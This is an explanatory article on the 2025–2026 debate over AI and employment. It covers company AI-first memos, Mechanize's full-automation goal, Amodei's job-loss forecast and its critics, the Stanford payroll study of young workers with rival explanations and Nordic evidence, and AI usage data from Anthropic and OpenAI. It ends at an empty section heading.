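# The 2025 debate on AI, jobs and explosive economic growth

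## AI-first companies and the warnings of job loss

The economics of artificial intelligence concerns what happens to jobs, wages and growth as machines take on paid work. By early 2025 large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could summarise documents, review contracts and write computer code. Companies were also starting to use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. These systems made frequent mistakes and went off track in long tasks. Economists, executives and AI researchers disagreed that year about whether companies were already replacing staff with AI, whether employment data showed it, and what would happen to growth and to people if AI could do all work.

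In this debate, automation means using AI to do a task in a person's place, while augmentation means using it to help a person do the task. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. A high score doesn't mean that the occupation has lost jobs. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Full automation is the point at which machines can do every task that people do for pay.

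### The Shopify and Duolingo memos

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, sent his staff a memo on 20 March 2025 and published it on X on 7 April because, he said, someone was leaking it. The memo made using AI a basic expectation of every employee, including executives. Teams were to rely on AI when building prototypes, and performance and peer reviews would include questions about how people used it. In the rule that drew the most attention, Lütke wrote that teams asking for more staff or resources must first show why they "cannot get what they want done using AI." He suggested that they imagine how their area would look if autonomous AI agents were already part of the team.

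The memo neither forecasts job losses nor announces dismissals. Its rule applies to adding staff. Lütke described Shopify as growing by 20 to 40 percent a year, so the company could follow the rule and still add people, or keep staff numbers flat while sales rose. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* objects that a team can't prove a negative, and much depends on how hard a manager expects the team to try. Lütke also wrote that some colleagues had used AI to get a hundred times the usual work done, but he gave no examples. BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't* compares such claims with a 2023 study of customer-support agents, in which AI tools raised productivity by 14 percent on average and did little for the most experienced agents.

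Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, went further on 28 April. In a memo excerpted by Willison (2025), he announced that Duolingo would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle." The company would look for AI use when hiring and assess it in performance reviews, and a team would get new posts only if it could not automate more of its work. Von Ahn argued that teaching well takes an enormous amount of material, and that without AI the company would need decades to extend its content to more learners. PhilSTAR Life quotes him as preferring to move quickly and take "occasional small hits on quality" rather than miss the moment. But the memo also assured employees, whom the company calls Duos, that the plan "isn't about replacing Duos with AI", according to The Express Tribune's *Duolingo to cut contractor roles as it adopts AI-first model*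 (2025).

The assurance did not satisfy many people. After weeks of protest inside the company and online, von Ahn clarified his position in May in a statement reproduced in Entrepreneur's *'Continuing to Hire'*. In August, according to Fortune (2025), he conceded that the memo had lacked context and insisted that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees. He said that contractor numbers would rise and fall with the company's needs and that salaried staff would get more done with AI.

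These clarifications retract less than they seem to. The April memo was aimed at contractors from the start, and in it von Ahn wrote that Duolingo had already replaced a slow, manual process for making content with an AI-based one, which is automation in the strict sense. A contractor who stops getting assignments still loses income, but may never be counted in layoffs.

### Mechanize and the automation of all work

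Between the two memos, on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a startup with a much larger aim, "the full automation of the economy." All three founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022 to study what drives AI progress and how it will affect the economy. Their backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison.

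Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces, along with tests and training data. The method behind them is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades each attempt, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. According to the founders, models at the time were unreliable, handled long contexts badly, struggled to act independently, and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails." The simulated jobs would therefore run for a long time, require coordination with others, include obstacles that force a change of priorities, and often lack any clear criterion of success. That last feature makes reinforcement learning difficult, because the method needs a score and jobs without a clear criterion are the hardest to score.

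Employers pay workers about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, and the founders treated this as the size of their market. They were betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour and not from "geniuses in a data center", an echo of a favourite phrase of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The $60 trillion figure helps explain why investors might be interested, but it is not evidence that the project is feasible. It also values the work at today's prices. If machines could do the work cheaply, competition between their suppliers would probably push the total price far below $60 trillion, and much of the gain would go to the buyers.

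*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports Besiroglu's answer, from an interview with TechCrunch, to the question of what people would live on. He said wages would rise because people would be more valuable in "complementary roles that AI cannot perform," and that if wages did fall, people also receive rents, dividends and government welfare. The first argument fits a partly automated economy. It cannot hold under full automation, which the company was founded to bring about, because by definition no such roles would remain. People's incomes would then depend on who owns the capital and what governments choose to redistribute, so somebody with no shares, no property and no vote in a rich country would get little.

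People who worried about AI risk criticised the announcement. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic on X saw the new company as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of more capable AI. That charge concerns the use of Epoch's work and the motives of some of its staff. It has no direct bearing on the accuracy of Epoch's estimates, though it gave outsiders a reason to check them. Besiroglu also said that Mechanize would begin with white-collar work, because manual labour would need robots. Its near-term targets were therefore the same office jobs that other executives were starting to talk about.

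### Forecasts, cuts and "AI washing"

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. Jim Farley of Ford predicted that AI would replace nearly half of America's white-collar workers. In June, Fortune (2025) counted Andy Jassy's Amazon among the companies that expected AI to shrink their corporate staff.

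Later events did not always match these warnings. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) reported that Ford went on to hire several hundred more engineers, on the grounds that automated tools still needed people with deep technical knowledge to check their quality. By contrast, Amazon, HSBC, Standard Chartered and other large companies had announced by May 2026 that AI was replacing some of their jobs.

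Companies explained their job cuts in different ways. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) listed several early cuts, including 500 jobs at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, 5 percent of its staff, which the company linked to AI "reshaping every industry." Microsoft was laying off 6,000 people, many of them engineers, and Walmart was cutting 1,500 corporate jobs to simplify its operations. Axios presented both as signs of the coming change but quoted neither company as blaming AI. It also noted that Meta announced a 5 percent reduction shortly after Zuckerberg's remark, but offered no link beyond the timing. Later, Evan Spiegel of Snap cut about 1,000 people, some 16 percent of the workforce, and cited AI.

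Sceptics call some of this "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway because that sounds better to investors than weak sales or earlier over-hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, acknowledged the practice in February 2026 but said he expected more real displacement to come. It also describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90 percent of them said that AI had not affected employment at their workplaces in the three years since ChatGPT's release.

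The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025 for which employers gave AI as the reason, a figure that the Miami Herald repeats. The count depends on what employers choose to say, but even taken at face value, it comes to about three workers in every 10,000 in a labour force of roughly 170 million. That is hard to reconcile with the impression the companies' announcements gave.

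Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect on jobs. A hiring rule like Lütke's keeps vacancies from opening without causing layoffs, and Duolingo's contractors were never on the payroll. Axios reported that executives everywhere were privately discussing whether to pause job listings until they knew what AI could do, and disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could fill it. The charge of AI washing looks fair for the layoff headlines taken together, but it is almost impossible to test from outside for any single company, because nobody can observe the staff that the company would have kept without AI.

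Data on company spending show no sign that AI is replacing workers en masse either. The payments firm Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs tracked nearly 22,000 American businesses and found that headcount grew by 10.2 percent at the heaviest AI users, which spent over $30 per employee a month on it. But a thriving company has more money for both software and staff, so the figure cannot show that AI caused the hiring.

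### Amodei's warning and the replies

The most quoted forecast of 2025 came from Amodei, in an interview Axios published on 28 May. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting as the fields most at risk. He also thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow 10 percent a year while a fifth of people were out of work.

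Amodei reasoned from the steady improvement of AI models. Anthropic's own research showed that people in May 2025 were using AI mainly to augment their work, but he expected use to tip towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less." Axios described what he and others feared would happen next. Employers would notice the savings at about the same time, stop opening new posts, stop refilling old ones, and then replace existing staff with agents. Government and the public would notice late. Amodei's deeper worry was political, because he thought democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create.

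Amodei's first remedy was to warn people. He also pointed to Anthropic's published data on how people use its AI, Claude, and Axios listed retraining and better briefings for Congress among the ideas under discussion. The most concrete proposal was a "token tax", which would give the government perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models to redistribute. Axios added that this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as Amodei expected. Raising $1 trillion at 3 percent would require about $33 trillion of taxed revenue, more than half of Mechanize's estimate of the world's annual wage bill. The tax would therefore pay for large-scale support only if AI companies had already captured much of what employers now spend on labour, or after many years.

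Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang described Amodei as believing AI is so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang argued that some jobs would become obsolete but many new ones would appear, because "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people." The number of workers a company needs equals its output divided by output per worker, so higher productivity adds jobs only when sales grow faster than productivity. Many companies have achieved this in the past, and the dispute is over whether they will when the productivity gain is very large and arrives within a few years.

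Altman and his chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, argued that technology takes longer to spread through society than Amodei was suggesting, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*. Altman still expected whole categories of jobs to disappear, but he disagreed with Amodei about how soon.

All three men had a commercial interest in the debate. Amodei had spent the day of his interview on stage promoting a new model. He acknowledged the contradiction with his warning, and critics told him he was hyping his product. Huang sells chips to companies that build AI, and public alarm doesn't help those companies. The three men's arguments therefore have to be judged mostly on their merits rather than on the men's reputations.

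### The forecast after eighteen months

A year later, in May 2026, Altman told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, and that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports his explanation that he had underrated the human part of work. He had let an AI answer his messages, found that people care whom they are dealing with, and gone back to answering some himself. This is weak evidence for a claim about the whole labour market, and OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman also said the risk he had warned of "still may" come true. By October he was again telling young people that AI would upend jobs, and he advised them to start businesses.

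Amodei's position changed more, and Lichtenberg (2026) traces it in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and feared a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work. In May he sounded closer to Huang, arguing that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people spend their whole day on the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. By the arithmetic above, everyone keeps their job in that case only if demand for the work also grows tenfold.

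In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that significant and enduring job loss was a decent possibility and might be "an intrinsic property of the technology," so his May remarks were not quite the retraction that some newspapers took them for. He argued that the pace of change could overwhelm the adjustments that rescued employment after earlier inventions. By then he was proposing more specific remedies. He called for wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains.

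Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published a less pessimistic assessment in July 2026. He found no material effect of AI on American unemployment. Unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, relative to less exposed workers. No occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue had all its tasks handled by Claude. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the following year.

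The latest official figures support him so far. Unemployment was around 4 percent when Amodei gave his interview, and it was 4.0 percent in November 2026. But Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers shed 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. People who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed, so the rate could hide some of the damage, but not much. If all of the missing million were counted, the rate would be about 4.6 percent, and many of them will have left for reasons unrelated to AI. For unemployment to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range, about ten million more people would have to be out of work.

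The early end of Amodei's period, May 2026, has passed without the job losses he warned of. The late end, May 2030, is almost three and a half years away. His premise about the technology has held up well, at least in his own industry, where he reports that AI now writes most of the code at the major companies. But employers have not replaced people en masse, and so far Altman's point about slow diffusion describes the record better than Amodei's sequence does.

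The national rate is an insensitive test of the other half of the forecast, though, because entry-level office workers are a small part of the labour force. Their employment could fall considerably before the national rate changed noticeably. McCrory himself noted that hiring of young workers had weakened in the most exposed occupations, the pattern that Stanford researchers had reported from payroll records in 2025.

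## The Stanford payroll study of young workers and its critics

The Stanford study added to a debate that had started in the spring of 2025 over unemployment among new graduates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.8 percent in March 2025 and wrote that their job market had "deteriorated noticeably" that quarter, Fortune (2025) reported. The rate had been 4.4 percent in January 2024, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

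That April, the journalist Derek Thompson offered three explanations in The Atlantic's *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market*. Young people's job prospects might never have recovered from the pandemic, or even from the 2008 recession. A degree might give less of an advantage than it did 15 years earlier. Or AI might be taking over work that new graduates do, such as digesting information and writing reports. In May, the consultancy Oxford Economics gave the third explanation some support. Its report *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025) attributed the rise in graduate unemployment mainly to a change in technology hiring while the supply of graduates was growing fast, but said there were also signs that AI was displacing entry-level jobs. The headline of Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025) mentioned only AI. Waldron,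 in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, traces most of the later stories about struggling graduates to the New York Fed and Oxford reports.

Others thought the findings could be explained without AI. American Action Forum pointed out that employers had two openings for every unemployed person in March 2022 and one by March 2025. A hiring slowdown most hurts people who don't yet have a job. The market analyst Ed Yardeni suspected that too many students had chosen computing. Fortune (2025) reported his remark alongside figures showing that the number of college graduates grew by 74.9 percent between 1993 and 2023, while the number of people with only a high school diploma grew by 14 percent.

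All of these explanations predict more unemployed graduates, so the unemployment rate can't be used to tell them apart. A better test is to compare young people in jobs that AI can do with young people in jobs it can't.

### What the payroll records show

The government's monthly household survey is too small for that comparison. It reaches around 50,000 employed people of all ages, which leaves only a few young workers in most occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), first released in August 2025, instead used payroll data from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. Its sample included at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 every month. The title compares these workers to the canaries that miners once carried to warn them of gas.

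The three Stanford researchers kept only firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021, so that a company joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or firing. They counted full-time staff, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, and sorted their occupations into five groups by AI exposure. They took the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, who treat a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Tasks that would need extra software count as half. Cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed group, registered nurses in the middle one, and software developers in the most exposed. The researchers then tracked employment in each group, split into six age bands, from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They used the older bands as a check, because most other shocks to an occupation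 should affect its experienced staff too.

In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

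Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent, so the 19 percent gap does not mean that 19 percent of young people's jobs disappeared. Someone who becomes a nursing assistant instead of a customer service agent widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in customer service and raising it in nursing.

The headline figure rose from 13 percent in the first version to 16 and then 19, but the third figure was measured differently. The first two came from a regression that compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole company. The third comes from the simple comparison above. By that measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

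The older method now gives a weaker result. After the team improved how it matches job titles to occupations and applied the original filters to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed group fell to about 5 percent, less than half its former size and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the next group held at about 12 percent. The team discloses this in an appendix and prefers the plain measure because it requires no modelling choices. But the plain measure lacks the protection against company-wide shocks that made the first version persuasive.

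The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young people left those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. Base pay barely diverged, but the records omit bonuses and shares, which make up more of the pay in well-paid exposed work.

The declines also vary with how people use AI. The researchers took usage data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude as automating or augmenting a task. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower, and the association weakened with age. Augmenting use had no such association. The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind that textbooks contain and new graduates mostly bring, more easily than the tacit knowledge people pick up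 on the job. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI played a role, since there is no obvious reason a general slump in office hiring would produce it.

### Interest rates and the ageing of a cohort

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), proposed that rising interest rates were the cause instead. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they found that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had just begun its sharpest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. About 38 percent of the most exposed workers, but less than 2 percent of the least exposed, are in information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They also noted that almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and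 customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not sell a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until that August.

Their other argument is that a hiring freeze across all ages looks like job losses concentrated among the young. In an occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, the band from 22 to 25 has 400 people. If nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the band shrinks to 300, a fall of 25 percent. Older bands stay the same size because they gain as many people from the band below as they lose. In line with a freeze across all ages, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior roles had fallen roughly in parallel.

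The Stanford team answered the interest-rate argument in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which showed that occupations with high AI exposure are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the estimated gap, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The reply is not conclusive, because the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

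The Stanford team conceded that the decline within firms becomes noticeable only in 2024 and that the earlier fall had at least partly other causes. This makes their case more plausible, since it no longer requires companies to have reorganised around an unreliable chatbot within six months.

The ageing argument is harder to dismiss because it applies to any hiring slowdown that is deeper in exposed occupations, whatever the cause. The Stanford researchers reply that they see a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed work rely more equally on newcomers. In any case, the example explains why a slowdown shows up among the young, but not why hiring in exposed occupations slowed more than elsewhere and had not recovered four years later.

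### Remote work, education and the years before ChatGPT

Remote work is one possible explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, that junior employees are a worse bargain for a company that has to train them remotely, and that remote work also lets companies recruit experienced people from across the country. A New York Fed analysis quoted by FlowingData is consistent with this. In occupations that people can do remotely, unemployment among young graduates rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older workers.

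The Stanford team tested these rival explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in the factor each explanation cites. The table shows the resulting gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups, for ages 22 to 25. An estimate is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Adjustment | Gap, percentage points | Standard error |
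|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Remote work explains little of the gap in the payroll data. The pattern also appears in occupations that people can't easily do from home, including some with fairly high AI exposure, such as bank tellers and receptionists. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link with AI largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that calculation with ADP records and got the opposite result. The disagreement probably comes from differences in the data, but nobody has yet resolved it.

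Education matters much more. Adjusting for the share of graduates in an occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample of firms it leaves only 6 points. Exposure and education are hard to separate, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent graduates. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, then adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is the better figure. If the pandemic damaged students' skills, or demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, 9 is better. The paper treats the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right, though the lower one is barely distinguishable from zero statistically.

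They also concede that exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT. In November 2025 they had written that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment in earlier years. The 2026 version shows that the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, but the decline continued for another 17 points, which a simple rebound would not explain. This is evidence against a temporary distortion, but not against some other lasting change that began at about the same time.

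The study's most important concession about its headline figure is that national data show a much smaller gap between the most and least exposed groups. Between 2022 and 2024 that gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, where the margin of error includes zero. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Bureau weights its respondents, since the unweighted count gives nearly 5 points. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than their peers and the payroll records show them doing slightly worse. ADP's clients are also larger than the average American firm, and some of the missing hires may have gone to smaller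 companies. The decline in white-collar industries therefore looks real, but 19 percent is not an estimate for the whole country.

### Why the totals hardly move

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked for a broader shift of workers out of occupations exposed to AI, which would be expected if AI were replacing workers en masse. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure held steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but this had begun before ChatGPT's release. A 2025 analysis by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

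The Stanford team cites both results to support its first finding, that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment in those two groups lowers employment for the age band by about 6 percent, and growth in the other groups offsets most of that. The loss in exposed jobs is at most roughly 0.6 percent of employment in the whole sample, while total employment grew by about 6 percent over the period. The Brookings researchers admit that their method might miss a small effect, though it would detect a large one.

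In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found that employment fell only among the young. The drop came mainly from fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate, and not from layoffs, so unemployment figures may not show it.

### Denmark, Sweden and Finland

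Exposure scores show where employers could use AI, but not whether they do. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) therefore asked workers directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's arrival. Two years after its arrival, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction, even among daily users.

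Early-career employment in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut their young staff no more than workplaces that didn't. This is the most direct evidence against the Stanford interpretation, because firms that haven't adopted AI are unlikely to have replaced workers with it. The 2026 revision of the Danish study, previously titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, puts more weight on changes inside jobs. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output.

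But the Danish records end in December 2024, soon after the decline became noticeable inside American firms and before agents were widely used. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss losses at firms that hold back hiring in expectation of AI. American comparisons of this kind have produced conflicting results. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum classed firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate AI, and found junior employment 9 to 10 percent lower at those firms than at others. In the Ramp and Revelio data, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12 percent in two years at the firms that spent the most on AI.

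Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, which helps separate the effects of the two. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) examined 4.6 million job advertisements and found that postings fell after the rate rise, with at most a small further drop in exposed occupations after ChatGPT. This supports Iscenko and Curto Millet's interest-rate argument. But employment records for the whole population show that, by early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed work at the same employers, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3 percent. Interest rates could explain the number of vacancies without explaining why fewer of them went to the young. The Swedish groups had also diverged somewhat before ChatGPT,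 although in the opposite direction for the youngest.

*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) contradicts this. It repeated the Stanford analysis on private-sector records covering about 1.3 million people a month and found that employment of young workers followed much the same path at every level of exposure up to September 2025. Within firms, it had if anything grown more in exposed jobs. Low uptake is an unlikely reason, since 37 percent of employed Finns used generative AI at work in 2025. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that Finnish institutions and policies protected entry-level jobs, but they don't test this explanation, which would also have to account for why the same didn't happen in Sweden. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers found no displacement of young people in Norway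 either, where workplace use is also high by European standards.

### The graduates of 2026

By April 2026 Thompson had changed his mind three times about whether AI was replacing young workers, as he admits in *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal* (2026). Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group had become more doubtful. *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* reports his finding that young people without degrees were faring even worse than graduates, which would be surprising if AI were mainly taking graduate jobs. The advantage of having a degree had been shrinking since the Great Recession, long before ChatGPT.

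The graduates of summer 2026 were the first to look for work after AI use had become widespread in companies. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to track unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree from June through August. Graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by almost two points, but there was still no significant increase for 2026. They found some link between unemployment and remote work.

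The survey's small samples could hide a modest effect. Fairlie and Wu also measure a different outcome from the Stanford team. A graduate who can't get a first job in software may take one in a shop, and would then count as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures but be missing from an exposed occupation in the payroll records. The New York Fed's latest update is consistent with this. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that unemployment among recent graduates had eased to 5.2 percent, but that 42.5 percent of them were in jobs that don't usually require a degree, a percentage point more than at the start of the year.

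## What AI does at work: usage data, tests and growth estimates

Payroll records show who has a job, but not what AI does in it. Chatbot companies can learn more from their records of what people ask for. In February 2025, Anthropic began publishing analyses of these records as the Anthropic Economic Index, which is the source of the usage data in the Stanford study.

### What people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do

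The first paper in the series, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), covers more than four million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. An automated system matches each conversation to an entry in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. Researchers see totals rather than individual transcripts. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use, and in about 36 percent of occupations people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

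The system also sorts conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation: directive conversations, in which someone hands over a whole task such as translating a document, and feedback loops, in which the person only asks for adjustments. In the other three, which count as augmentation, people develop a piece of work together with Claude, ask it to check something they have done, or use it to learn. In the first paper, 57 percent of conversations were augmentation and 43 percent were automation. Readers can infer little about jobs from these labels, because a translator who gives Claude a dull contract and an employer who no longer hires translators would both show up as directive use.

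The March 2025 report, which followed the release of a new model, found the split almost unchanged. By September, directive conversations had grown from 27 to 39 percent of the total in about eight months, which eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* described as a sign of users' growing trust. The September report also covered the API, the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through the API as automation, against about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai. The API itself accounts for some of that difference, since nobody is there to collaborate with Claude when a program sends it thousands of customer messages overnight.

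The trend on the chat site then appeared to reverse. Augmentation was back to 52 percent in November 2025 and reached 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. But coding had been moving from the chat site to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Anthropic (2026) explains in its March report that Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, which the system then labels as separate tasks. The percentages now depend partly on where people do their coding, so they are a poor guide to how much people delegate.

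The June report by Anthropic (2026) has a better measure, a score from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides on its own. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when asking for the same kind of output. The median conversation for a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. People therefore delegate more to Claude than the chat figures suggest.

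By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations. That figure is cumulative across successive samples, so it is not directly comparable with the original 36 percent. All these numbers cover only one company's customers. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February, while such occupations account for 4 percent of American employment. Anthropic can't see what job a user has, so a tenant asking about a lease may look like a lawyer at work. It also can't see whether anyone uses the result.

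ChatGPT has a broader range of users than Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published by Chatterji and colleagues in September 2025, used automated classifiers to sort about a million conversations from consumer accounts. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later, though work use also grew in absolute terms. The most common use at work was writing, mostly editing text that the user supplied. Programming made up only about 4 percent of all messages. The study understates work use because it left out business accounts, but its results still suggest that the programmers who use Claude are not typical of AI users.

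### When AI companies study their own effects

In June 2025 Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program, which offered outside researchers grants of up to $50,000, planned policy forums in Washington and Europe, and promised more usage data. In October it published a list of policy ideas, ranging from retraining subsidies to measures for severe disruption, such as token taxes and public funds that would own stakes in AI. Microsoft had matched 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot to the same government list of tasks that summer, and OpenAI had its own team under a chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

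These companies decide which data to release and which findings to publish, and economists who depend on them for data or money may hesitate to displease them. In December 2025, WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economists were under pressure to advocate for the company.

However, the companies have also published some unflattering results. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, much as the payroll studies did. Readers can give an unflattering result more weight than a reassuring one, but they still cannot tell what a company chose not to publish. Outsiders would need access to the underlying records to test the findings properly.

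### GDPval and the rest of the job

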